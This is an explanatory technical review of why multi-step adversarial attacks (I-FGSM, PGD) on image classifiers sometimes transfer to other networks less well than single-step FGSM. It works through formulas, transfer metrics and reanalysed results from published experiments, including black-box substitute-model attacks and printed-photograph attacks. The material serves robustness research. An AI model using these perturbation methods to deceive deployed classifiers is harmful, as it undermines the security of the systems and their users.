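# Why multi-step adversarial attacks can transfer less well between neural networks than single-step attacks

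## How the two kinds of attack work and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration, called a perturbation, can be too faint for a person to notice. A perturbation developed on one neural network will often fool a second network with different weights, or even a different design. Researchers call this transfer, or transferability. It matters for security because an attacker who can't see inside a system can develop the attack using a stand-in model.

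Many of these attacks follow the gradient of the network's error. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and moves the input the full allowed distance. A multi-step attack, also called iterative, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Multi-step attacks are generally more effective on the network that supplies the gradients, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that their perturbations transferred less often than single-step ones. Much of the debate since then has been about step sizes, perturbation sizes and how transfer is counted, so these terms need careful definitions.

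### Losses, gradients and the two models

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image 299 pixels on a side has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 of them, each between 0 and 255. The network computes a probability for each class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest probability. Most experiments on transfer use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The loss measures how badly the network does on a given image and label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient,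 ∇ₓJ, which has one entry for each pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 268,203 entries in one pass.

Computing this gradient requires full access to a network. The network that supplies the gradient is the source model. The attacker then tries the finished perturbation on the target model, without using that model's gradients. Other names are common, such as "surrogate" and "victim" in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred such attacks.

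Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular wrong class, called the chosen label. "Targeted" refers to this label, so an untargeted attack still has a target model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) state the two conditions formally in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. If x is the original image, y its correct class, x* the altered image and f(x) the class the model assigns to x, an untargeted attack needs f(x*) ≠ y and a targeted one needs f(x*) = y*, where y* is the chosen label. In both cases x* must stay within a fixed distance of x.

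### One step

The standard single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. The attack adds ε to a pixel value where the gradient entry is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, regardless of the entry's size.

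Using only the signs of the gradient entries, and ignoring their sizes, increases the loss as much as possible if the loss is linear. Suppose that adding a perturbation δ changes the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where the g's are the gradient entries and stay constant as the image changes. Each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε independently of the others, so each term can reach its maximum of ε|gᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Pixels with small gradient entries should therefore move as far as those with large ones. The total increase in loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, or εmn, where m is the average of the |gᵢ| and n is the number of entries.

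The original argument depended on the factor n, because the limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, while the gain grows with the number of pixels. With 268,203 values and an average gradient entry of 0.0001, moving every value by one unit would raise a linear loss by almost 27. For logistic regression, whose loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the per-pixel limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That ε is about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the image experiments on transfer mostly use 16.

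Deep networks are only roughly linear, and perhaps not even roughly linear over the distance FGSM travels. A network built from piecewise-linear units divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many of these regions, and crosses them more densely than a line in a random direction does. The gradient at the clean image can therefore stop being accurate well before the end of the step. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that raising the FGSM budget sixteenfold, from 2 to 32, hardly changed the source model's error rate, which stayed between about 63% and 69%.

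### Many steps

The obvious repair is to look again along the way. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio apply FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Each step now computes the gradient at the current image xₜ instead of the original. After each step, clipping moves any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit and keeps all values between 0 and 255. The method's inventors called it the basic iterative method. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) notes that it is also called I-FGSM.

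There are two conventions for the step size α. The 2016 experiments used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 16 that gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its range, so it can still get there if its gradient reverses for two early steps. The other convention, which Wang and colleagues give as the definition of I-FGSM, is α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Their settings for untargeted attacks are ε = 16, α = 1.6 and T = 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Ten steps of 1.6 come to exactly 16, so a single reversed step leaves the pixel 12.8 from its original value.

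Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop with a random start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started each run at a uniformly random point within the budget and projected the result of each step back into the allowed region. When the budget limits how much each pixel value can change, projecting is the same as clipping. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a widely used library, implements the basic iterative method as PGD without the random start. Papers sometimes also use "PGD" for a run that starts at the clean image.

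Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from random points up to 100,000 times around single images from two small datasets. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, at angles close to 90 degrees. Many different perturbations therefore produce a similarly high loss on the source model, and nothing guarantees that they do equally well on another network.

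Both kinds of attack have a version that aims at a label. The attacker replaces the correct class in the formula with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

The subscript stands for "least likely", the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues chose it because ImageNet contains many nearly identical classes, and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeting the least likely class forces a more interesting mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. In their later experiments, this attack fooled the source model on more than 99% of images when repeated in small steps with clipping. Although the attack computes its perturbation for a specific class, they scored its transfer as untargeted,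 counting any wrong answer by the target model.

### An example with two pixels

Take an invented image with two pixel values and a budget of ε = 4. Let u and v be the changes to the two values, and suppose that on the source model the loss rises above its starting level (in arbitrary units) by

5u + 1.5v − uv

The gradient is 5 − v for the first pixel and 1.5 − u for the second. At the clean image, where u = v = 0, it is (5, 1.5). Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels up by the full budget, to (4, 4). This raises the loss by 20 + 6 − 16 = 10.

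I-FGSM with four steps of size 1 starts the same way, moving to (1, 1), where the gradient is (4, 0.5), and then to (2, 2), where the gradient is (3, −0.5). The second sign has flipped, so the third step goes to (3, 1) and the fourth to (4, 0), where the loss has risen by 20. With four more steps, clipping holds the first pixel at its limit of 4 while the second keeps falling. The attack then ends at (4, −4), where the loss has risen by 30, the most possible in the allowed square.

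A target model has the same gradient at the clean image but no bend, so its loss rises by 5u + 1.5v.

| Attack | End point | Rise on source model | Rise on target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (4, 4) | 10 | 26 |
| I-FGSM, 4 steps | (4, 0) | 20 | 20 |
| I-FGSM, 8 steps | (4, −4) | 30 | 14 |

In this example, attacks that do better on the source model do worse on the target, because the later steps follow a bend that only the source model has. The example was built to produce this result. If the target model had the same bend, the multi-step attack would beat the single-step attack on both models. Experiments are needed to show which case real networks resemble.

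### How large a perturbation is

The budget ε limits the maximum norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. It gives no information about the other pixels. One measure that does is the root-mean-square size, which Liu and colleagues use to report distortion:

RMS = √((δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n)

In the two-pixel example, FGSM's perturbation (4, 4) and the four-step attack's final perturbation (4, 0) both have a maximum of 4. The root-mean-square size is 4 for FGSM and √(16/2), about 2.8, for the four-step attack.

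In a full-size image the difference can be larger. FGSM moves practically every value by exactly ε, except those that reach the limits of 0 or 255, so at a budget of 16 its root-mean-square size is close to 16. A perturbation that moves one value in ten by 16 and the rest by 2 has the same maximum but a root-mean-square size of 5.4. Multi-step attacks produce perturbations more like this second kind when gradient signs flip between steps. With ten steps of 1.6, a value moves the full 16 if its gradient keeps the same sign, 9.6 if eight steps go one way and two the other, and 0 if the steps split evenly. If the signs were as random as coin tosses, the root-mean-square size after T steps would be about ε/√T, or 5.1 in this case.

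Real gradients are less erratic than coin flips, but the shortfall still occurs. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller average changes for I-FGSM than for FGSM at the same budget of 16, and attributes part of the transfer gap to this difference. The choice of norm also affects comparisons between papers. The perturbations in the main untargeted tests by Liu and colleagues have a root-mean-square size of about 23. Because a root-mean-square size cannot exceed the maximum change, these perturbations are larger than any that a maximum of 16 permits.

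### Counting what transfers

The transfer rate is the target model's error rate on only the perturbed images that fool the source model. The transferred error rate is the target model's error rate on all the perturbed images. Kurakin and colleagues reported both and tied each to a different attacker. The transfer rate applies to an attacker who first checks the images on the source model and uses only those that fool it. The transferred error rate applies to an attacker who alters every available image, hoping to cause as many errors as possible.

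The two measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Suppose both models classify 1,000 clean images correctly, and two attacks then give these invented counts:

| | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the source model | 650 | 990 |
| Images that fool both models | 360 | 450 |
| Images that fool only the target model | 60 | 0 |
| Transfer rate | 360/650 = 55% | 450/990 = 45% |
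| Transferred error rate | 420/1,000 = 42% | 450/1,000 = 45% |

The single-step attack's transfer rate is ten points higher than the multi-step attack's, but its transferred error rate is three points lower because the multi-step attack fools the target model on 30 more images. The multi-step attack has the lower transfer rate because it also fools the source model on more images, and each of those enlarges the denominator.

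Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, argues for using the conditional measure and counting only images that both models classify correctly when clean. He prefers this to the joint probability, which is the share of all images that fool both models (here 36% against 45%), because he thinks the joint figure mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the source. This is a fair objection, but conditioning makes it harder to compare attacks. The two rates are based on different sets of 650 and 990 images, and the larger set probably includes images that are harder to disturb. Restricting the comparison to images on which both attacks fool the source would address this problem.

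Papers name and define these measures differently. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call the conditional version the "fooling rate" and describe it as the most popular metric, but their own table of terms defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies, with no condition on the source. Wang and colleagues use an "attack success rate" that averages over all perturbed images, so it is a transferred error rate. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues report the target model's accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer. For targeted attacks, they report a matching rate, the share of perturbed images to which the target model assigns the chosen label. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) defines both a transfer rate and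 a transfer accuracy, and presents the transfer rate as new, although Kurakin and colleagues had tabulated a very similar measure seven years earlier.

Mistakes on clean images can also inflate the transferred error rate. The ordinary ImageNet network in the 2016 study classified 78.4% of unaltered photographs correctly, so an attack that did nothing would have scored nearly 22%. Liu and colleagues avoided this by testing only on 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly. Some results use a "top-5" error rate, which counts an error only when the correct class is missing from the network's five most probable answers. Error rates on the target model are lower under this rule than under the ordinary "top-1" rule, because pushing the correct class from first place to second no longer counts as an error.

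## Direct comparisons on the same networks

Kurakin and colleagues wrote mainly about training networks to resist adversarial examples. Their transfer experiment takes up about a page, with a second table in an appendix. The size of the single-step attack's lead looks rather different in the two tables.

### The 2016 experiment

The experiment used four image classifiers from the Inception family. Models A and B were Inception v3 networks that started from different random weights and were trained on the training images in a different order. Model C was Inception v3 with a different activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input. Model D was Inception v4, a newer and deeper design. The team trained all four from scratch. For each test, they drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random, computed perturbations on one network and tested the perturbed images on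 another. The perturbation budget was ε = 16, and the multi-step attacks took 20 steps of size 1.

They compared three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely attack. These are the results with A as the source model and B as the target:

| A to B | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on source model, top-1 | 65% | 78% | 100% |
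| Transfer rate, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Transferred error rate, top-1 | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Error on source model, top-5 | 46% | 76% | 94% |
| Transfer rate, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Transferred error rate, top-5 | 28% | 17% | 12% |

In the results given in the paper's main text, FGSM had the highest top-1 transfer rate for all twelve pairs of different networks (47% to 59%), followed by the basic iterative method (30% to 46%) and the least-likely attack (9% to 15%).

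The order was reversed on the source model. Kurakin and colleagues therefore suggested that the better an attack fools its source model, the less well it might transfer. They offered overfitting as a possible reason, since an iterative method may tune its perturbation to the particular parameters of one network, but said they had not studied this further. The experiment did not measure overfitting, and the idea is based on the order of three attacks that differ in more than their number of steps.

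Raising the perturbation budget ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source model by less than 1% for each attack, but increased the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. Evidently, many perturbations that fooled the source model at the smaller budget were too small to fool the target. This is an early sign that perturbation size matters for transfer even when it barely affects success on the source.

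### Counting all the images

The appendix gives the transferred error rates. From A to B, they are 52% for FGSM and 51% for the basic iterative method, compared with about 22% on clean images. The two attacks differ by only one point here, whereas their transfer rates differ by ten. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these error rates give no reason to prefer one attack to the other.

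Model A already misclassifies about 216 of 1,000 clean images. If those stay misclassified after the attack, FGSM newly fools A on about 430 images and the multi-step basic iterative method on about 560. With transfer rates of 56% for FGSM and 46% for the multi-step attack, a rough estimate is that about 240 and 260 of these images, respectively, fool both models. The multi-step attack therefore probably transferred on slightly more images, and its rate is lower because that count is divided by a larger number of images that newly fool A.

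The extra 130 images are also likely to be harder ones. FGSM failed on roughly that many images where the multi-step attack succeeded, and if a full-size step fails on an image for one Inception v3, it may well fail for another. If the multi-step attack transferred on 240 of the 430 easier images, as FGSM did, it would need to transfer on only about 20 of the 130 harder ones to reach its overall 46%. The paper has no image-by-image counts to confirm this, but the published figures are compatible with the two attacks transferring equally well on the easier images.

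However, that pair is the most favourable one for the multi-step attack. FGSM had the higher transferred error rate on all twelve pairs, by between 1 and 10 points. The average gap is 4.6 points, compared with 15.4 points for the transfer rates, so counting every image removes about two-thirds of the original gap.

Model C is a useful check because the two attacks fooled it almost equally often, with error rates of 70% for FGSM and 74% for the basic iterative method. By the same arithmetic, they newly fooled C on about 480 and 520 images. If FGSM had fooled C on 40 more images and none of them had transferred, its transfer rate from C to A would have dropped from 56% to about 52%, still above the multi-step attack's 44%. The choice of denominator therefore can't explain FGSM's higher transfer rate from C to A, though it can explain the result from A to B. FGSM's transferred error rates from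 C were also higher, by 6 points on A, 9 on B and 10 on D.

It also cannot explain the top-5 results. From A to B, the transferred error rate is 28% for FGSM and 17% for the basic iterative method, against about 6% on clean images. FGSM thus adds about 22 points of error and the multi-step attack about 11. The attacks look equal by top-1 error because both push the correct class out of first place on about half the images. On B, two-thirds of the multi-step attack's errors leave the correct class between second and fifth. On A, its top-5 error (76%) is nearly as high as its top-1 error (78%), so when it succeeds there, it nearly always pushes the correct class out of the top five. Much of this stronger effect seems not to transfer to B. The top-5 results are better evidence of a real difference in transfer than the 56% and 46% that people usually cite.

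### The effect of the least likely label

The most striking figure in the 2016 results, a transfer rate of 13%, belongs to the least-likely attack. Its transferred error rate from A to B is 32%, only about ten points above the error rate on clean images. Unlike FGSM, this attack both takes many steps and targets a chosen label, so its weak transfer can't be attributed to the number of steps alone.

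Separating the two changes requires a single-step attack with the same label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, ran one between standard versions of Inception v3 and v4, on 10,000 images with almost the same budget. Their error rates fill the gap in the 2016 table:

| Transferred error rate, top-1 | Inception v3 to v4 | Inception v4 to v3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45% | 47% |
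| Basic iterative | 42% | 43% |
| Single-step least-likely | 39% | 44% |
| Iterative least-likely | 27% | 30% |

In this table v3 is model A, except in the third row, where Tramèr and colleagues used separately trained networks and other images, so differences of a few points between that row and the rest mean little. The attack loses 3 to 6 points when only the label changes and 3 or 4 when only the number of steps changes. When both change, as in the last row, it loses 17 or 18 points, far more than the sum of the two separate losses.

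The loss function suggests a possible reason. Zhang and colleagues show how each attack changes a network's class scores, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities. An attack towards the least likely class raises the score for that class and lowers every other class in proportion to its current probability. On a clean image to which the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the first step pushes hard against the correct class. A few steps later that probability may have fallen to 0.01, and the push against the correct class has almost disappeared. The remaining steps go into raising the score for the least likely class, say "aeroplane", on the source model. In an attack on the true label, by contrast, every step pushes against the correct class. Kurakin and colleagues counted any wrong answer by the target model as a success, so the later steps of the least-likely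 attack would have added little to the success rate unless "aeroplane" itself transferred. Neither team tested this explanation.

Tramèr and colleagues also made an attack stronger on its source network but less transferable by adding a random step. They moved each pixel value up or down at random by half the perturbation budget, then took a single gradient step with the other half. On Inception v3, this raised the error caused by the single-step least-likely attack from 69.6% to 80.0%, but they report that the random step hindered transfer. Both versions take one gradient step, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. The smaller perturbation may explain it, because the random move and the gradient step cancel wherever they have opposite signs, leaving about half the values unchanged.

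The same paper reports that single-step and multi-step perturbations on a standard Inception v3 had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 over 1,000 images, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A multi-step attack evidently does much more than make small corrections to a single-step perturbation.

### Later comparisons

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, produced the comparison that most later work resembles. Their main subject was an iterative attack with momentum, but they included plain FGSM and I-FGSM as baselines. They chose 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, and they counted every perturbed image whether or not it fooled the source. The budget was 16 and I-FGSM took ten steps. Each cell gives the error rate for FGSM first and I-FGSM second:

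| Source model | On Inception v3 | On Inception v4 | On Inception-ResNet v2 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | (source) | 28.2 / 22.8 | 26.2 / 19.9 | 25.3 / 16.2 |
| Inception v4 | 32.7 / 35.8 | (source) | 26.6 / 24.7 | 27.2 / 19.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 32.6 / 37.8 | 28.1 / 20.8 | (source) | 25.8 / 22.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.0 / 26.7 | 28.2 / 22.7 | 27.5 / 21.2 | (source) |

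FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairs. The exceptions are the transfers from Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3. On average, FGSM's success rate is 4.4 points higher, close to the 4.6-point gap in the appendix of the 2016 paper, although the networks, step sizes and image selection all differed. On the source models, I-FGSM's success rate was at least 98.6%, while FGSM's was between 55% and 73%.

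The I-FGSM result on the source models is surprising because in the 2016 experiment the basic iterative method produced only 73% to 79% error on its own source, including mistakes on clean images. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy. The two experiments compared FGSM with multi-step attacks of quite different strength and still found a similar gap on other networks. This fits poorly with a simple rule that more success on the source means less transfer.

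Dong and colleagues nevertheless favoured overfitting as the explanation, and offered more evidence for it than the 2016 paper had. With Inception v3 as the source, they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 and found that I-FGSM's success on the other three networks gradually declined, which they took as proof. But their step size was the budget divided by the number of steps, so adding steps also made each one shorter, which left less room to recover from a reversal and made the final perturbation smaller. They noticed a version of this problem themselves, remarking that momentum's steadier direction makes perturbations larger and that this might help them transfer.

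Within months, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) reported the opposite result in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, and stated that it contradicted Kurakin and colleagues. They tested six ImageNet networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families on 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. The multi-step attack took five steps of size 5, with a maximum perturbation of 15. It transferred better than FGSM on 22 of the 30 source-target pairs. From DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 it fooled the target on 73.6% of images, against 38.5% for FGSM. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 the figures were 43.4% and 36.9%.

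In all eight pairs where FGSM transferred better, the source was one of the two VGG networks and the target was a ResNet or DenseNet. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, for example, FGSM fooled the target on 35.5% of images and the multi-step attack on 26.8%. From one VGG network to the other, the multi-step attack fooled the target on about 91% of images and FGSM on about 60%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the better method depends on how similar the source and target are.

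Similarity between the networks can't be the whole explanation. Models A and B in 2016 had the same architecture, yet the multi-step attack at best matched the single-step attack. Step size is an obvious possible cause, because three steps of 5 reach the limit of 15 with two steps left, while ten steps of 1.6 only just reach 16. But Wu and colleagues used the same step size for every pair, so it can't explain why VGG sources behaved differently from the rest. Both the attack settings and the pair of networks seem to matter.

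In a much larger survey, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested transfer across 306 pairs of 18 ImageNet networks, counting attacks whether or not they fooled the source network. They found that untargeted FGSM attacks transferred at least as well as I-FGSM attacks, and that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. They too divided the budget by the number of steps. Their I-FGSM budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 26 to 77 on the usual scale, well above those in the other studies.

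An overall ranking also hides how much transfer in Su and colleagues' results depended on network family. I-FGSM's transfer was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets and among VGG networks, but it could be much worse between families. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern. However, perturbations made on VGG networks transferred better than any others in Su and colleagues' tests, but worse than any others outside their own family in Wu and colleagues' six-network test. A ranking of attacks from one set of networks may not hold for another.

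The exact attack settings used in 2016 can give a very different transfer rate on other networks. Seiler, Trautmann and Kerschke (2020), in *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries*, used 20 steps of size 1 with a budget of 16 between two VGG-style networks of the same design. The target correctly classified only 23.8% of the images that fooled the source, so about 76% transferred, compared with 46% between the two Inception v3 networks. This shows that small steps don't always transfer badly. However, Seiler and colleagues used smaller images and 100 classes instead of 1,000, and they didn't measure how well FGSM transferred, so their result doesn't show which attack was better.

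The single-step attack, FGSM, still transfers better than the multi-step attack in some current benchmarks. In 2026, Wang and colleagues computed both attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other standard networks, including four vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. FGSM had the higher success rate on all seven, with 54.6% versus 36.5% on VGG-16, 32.8% versus 17.7% on Inception v3, and 11.9% versus 7.5% on the transformer ViT. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 itself on only 49.2% of images, a lower rate than on VGG-16, though VGG-16's mistakes on clean images may have added to its figure. The multi-step attack again took ten steps of 1.6, so this result does not independently test the effect of step size. Zhang and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that I-FGSM overtakes FGSM when it has enough steps.

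### Printed photographs

Before their transfer experiment, Kurakin and colleagues compared the same three attacks on photographs of printed images. They computed the perturbations on an Inception v3, printed the images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to find, straighten and crop the pictures, and the same Inception v3 classified the crops. They took the photographs in ordinary indoor light and made no special effort to control the angle or distance. Each combination of attack and budget had 102 randomly chosen images, less a few from photographs in which the software couldn't find the codes.

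For each attack the team calculated a destruction rate. This starts from the images that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed, and gives the share that it classified correctly again after the photograph. With a budget of 16 the top-1 results were:

| | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on digital images | 63.7% | 71.6% | 99.0% |
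| Error on photographs | 63.6% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Destruction rate, random images | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| Destruction rate, preselected images | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images hardly changed FGSM's error rate, but it reversed the order of the attacks. Photographing clean images also raised their error rate, to between 20% and 29%, so the least-likely attack added little to the error on photographs. With only about 100 images per attack, the 13-point difference between FGSM and the basic iterative method on photographs is less than two standard errors. The difference is much clearer on the preselected images.

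For that last row, the team kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and confidently misclassified after the digital perturbation. The prediction had to be wrong under both the top-1 and top-5 rules, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong answer. With FGSM, more of these images survived being photographed than in the random sample, as one would expect, but with the multi-step attacks fewer did. Kurakin and colleagues thought that multi-step attacks reach very high confidence through subtle, coordinated changes to many pixels, which a photograph disrupts. The same selection problem as before applies, since FGSM seldom produces confident mistakes and the images on which it does are probably easy to attack. That might explain FGSM's 5.1%, but it doesn't explain why confident multi-step images did worse than ordinary ones.

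The team also applied simpler changes to 1,000 digital images. Adjusting brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of successful FGSM and basic iterative perturbations. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, with rates that could reach 80% to 90% for the iterative methods. Unlike a shift in brightness, these three changes disturb the fine detail of an image. Overall, FGSM perturbations survived most often and those from the least-likely attack survived least often.

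This experiment resembles transfer between models. In both, the attacker computes a perturbation on one system and tries it on another whose gradients were not used in the attack. Kurakin and colleagues described their images as having transferred to "the union of the camera and Inception". An attack that relies on exact pixel values should be less effective in either case.

But the photographs were classified by the source model itself, with its weights unchanged. Overfitting to a network's parameters, the explanation the later 2016 paper proposed, therefore can't be why photographing the images undid so many multi-step perturbations. The camera altered the input, and the multi-step perturbations were finer and didn't always use the full size limit. A perturbation that changes many pixels by less than the limit is easier for paper, blur or compression to wipe out, and it may be less effective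 on a second network for the same reason. Printed images also fooled a different network in a phone app, but only as a demonstration, without counts.

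## Experiments that control perturbation size, step size and step count

Photographing the images most disrupted the finer perturbations, which left part of the size limit unused. Under the settings that most papers use, multi-step attacks also produce such perturbations on ordinary digital images. These settings make the step size α equal to the size limit ε divided by the number of steps T, so a pixel value that moves in the opposite direction for even one step ends short of its limit. Two attacks with the same limit of 16 can therefore change an image by very different amounts, which might explain some or all of the transfer gap.

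### How much of the budget each attack spends

Take ε = 16 and T = 10, so that each step moves a pixel value by 1.6, and suppose that a coin toss decides the sign of the gradient at each step. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten signs. In 252 of them the ups and downs cancel, and the value ends where it began. It ends 3.2 away in 420 sequences, 6.4 away in 240, 9.6 in 90, 12.8 in 20 and the full 16 in just 2. The average movement is

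(420 × 3.2 + 240 × 6.4 + 90 × 9.6 + 20 × 12.8 + 2 × 16) / 1,024 ≈ 3.9

FGSM would move the same value by 16, about four times as far. The root-mean-square size of 5.1 is slightly higher than this average because squaring gives more weight to the few large movements.

*Is FGSM Optimal or Necessary for L∞ Adversarial Attack?* (Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, 2021) reports the average movement for two attacks with the same budget, step size and step count. It was about 3.3 for I-FGSM and about 9.9 for I-FGSM with momentum, which steps along a running total of past gradients and so reverses less often. Both attacks aimed at a chosen label and used three networks together as the source, so an untargeted attack on a single network might give somewhat different figures.

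The measured 3.3 is below the average expected if the sign of each step were random, so gradient signs in these attacks must have reversed more often than they would by chance. Overshooting could cause this. When a step carries a pixel value past the best point for the source model, the next gradient points back the other way.

Larger perturbations generally transfer better. Su and colleagues found that I-FGSM transferred better with each increase in the perturbation budget. They also found that attacks designed to find a very small perturbation, including Carlini and Wagner's, transferred much worse than I-FGSM. Requiring the source model to make a more confident mistake helped these attacks only slightly.

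Dong and colleagues varied the perturbation budget from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-152 as the target. The success rates of both FGSM and I-FGSM on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to the budget. They kept the step size at 1, so I-FGSM took more steps as the budget grew. I-FGSM transferred better with 40 steps and a budget of 40 than with 10 steps and a budget of 10, so any harm from the extra steps was smaller than the benefit of the larger budget.

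This proportional growth allows a rough comparison of the two attacks at equal perturbation size. With a budget of 16, FGSM fooled ResNet-152 on 25.3% of images and ten-step I-FGSM on 16.2%. If I-FGSM's perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 5, as in the coin-toss case, FGSM perturbations of that size would fool ResNet-152 on only about 8% of images, about half I-FGSM's rate. The size of 5 is a guess, because Dong and colleagues did not measure the perturbations in this experiment. Still, the estimate suggests that FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM at equal budget but not at equal perturbation size.

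### Matching the size of the perturbations

Liu and colleagues had already compared single-step and multi-step attacks at equal root-mean-square size in 2016, though they did not compare FGSM with I-FGSM. Their multi-step attack ran Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks, for 100 steps on the pixel values. The two single-step attacks were FGSM and the fast gradient method, which moves each pixel value in proportion to its gradient entry. All three attacks used the same loss.

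They adjusted the attacks so that the perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. For Adam, they did this by setting the learning rate, which roughly determines how far a pixel can move in one step, to 4, with no penalty on distance. In preliminary tests, writing the desired size into the objective gave similar transfer.

Converted from accuracies to error rates and averaged over the other four networks, the results on their 100 images were:

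| Source model | Adam, 100 steps | Fast gradient, 1 step | FGSM, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 85% | 86% | 78% |
| ResNet-101 | 82% | 84% | 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 79% | 73% |
| VGG-16 | 85% | 86% | 81% |
| GoogLeNet | 68% | 79% | 62% |

For the first four source models, the 100-step attack and the fast gradient method are within two points of each other, which is well within the noise for 100 images. The 99 extra gradient computations had no measurable effect on transfer from these models.

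GoogLeNet is the exception. The single-step attack transferred better from GoogLeNet to each of the three ResNets, by 13 to 17 points, and the two attacks tied on VGG-16. The Adam perturbations were slightly smaller (22.6 against 23.5), but this 4% difference seems too small to explain the gap. This looks like a real case of a multi-step attack transferring less well at nearly equal perturbation size.

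FGSM transferred worst from every source model. This is the opposite of what one would expect if single-step sign perturbations had some special ability to transfer. A short calculation shows why FGSM is at a disadvantage when root-mean-square size is the limit. If the loss is linear, a perturbation δ raises it by g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. For a fixed value of δ₁² + … + δₙ², this sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to gᵢ, which is the fast gradient method. A perturbation of the same size that uses only signs achieves a fraction of that maximum:

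(average of |gᵢ|) / (root mean square of gᵢ)

If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fraction is √(2/π), or about 0.80. It is lower if a few entries are much larger than the rest. FGSM is the best single step when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as it does in almost all transfer experiments, so part of its success there comes from the choice of limit.

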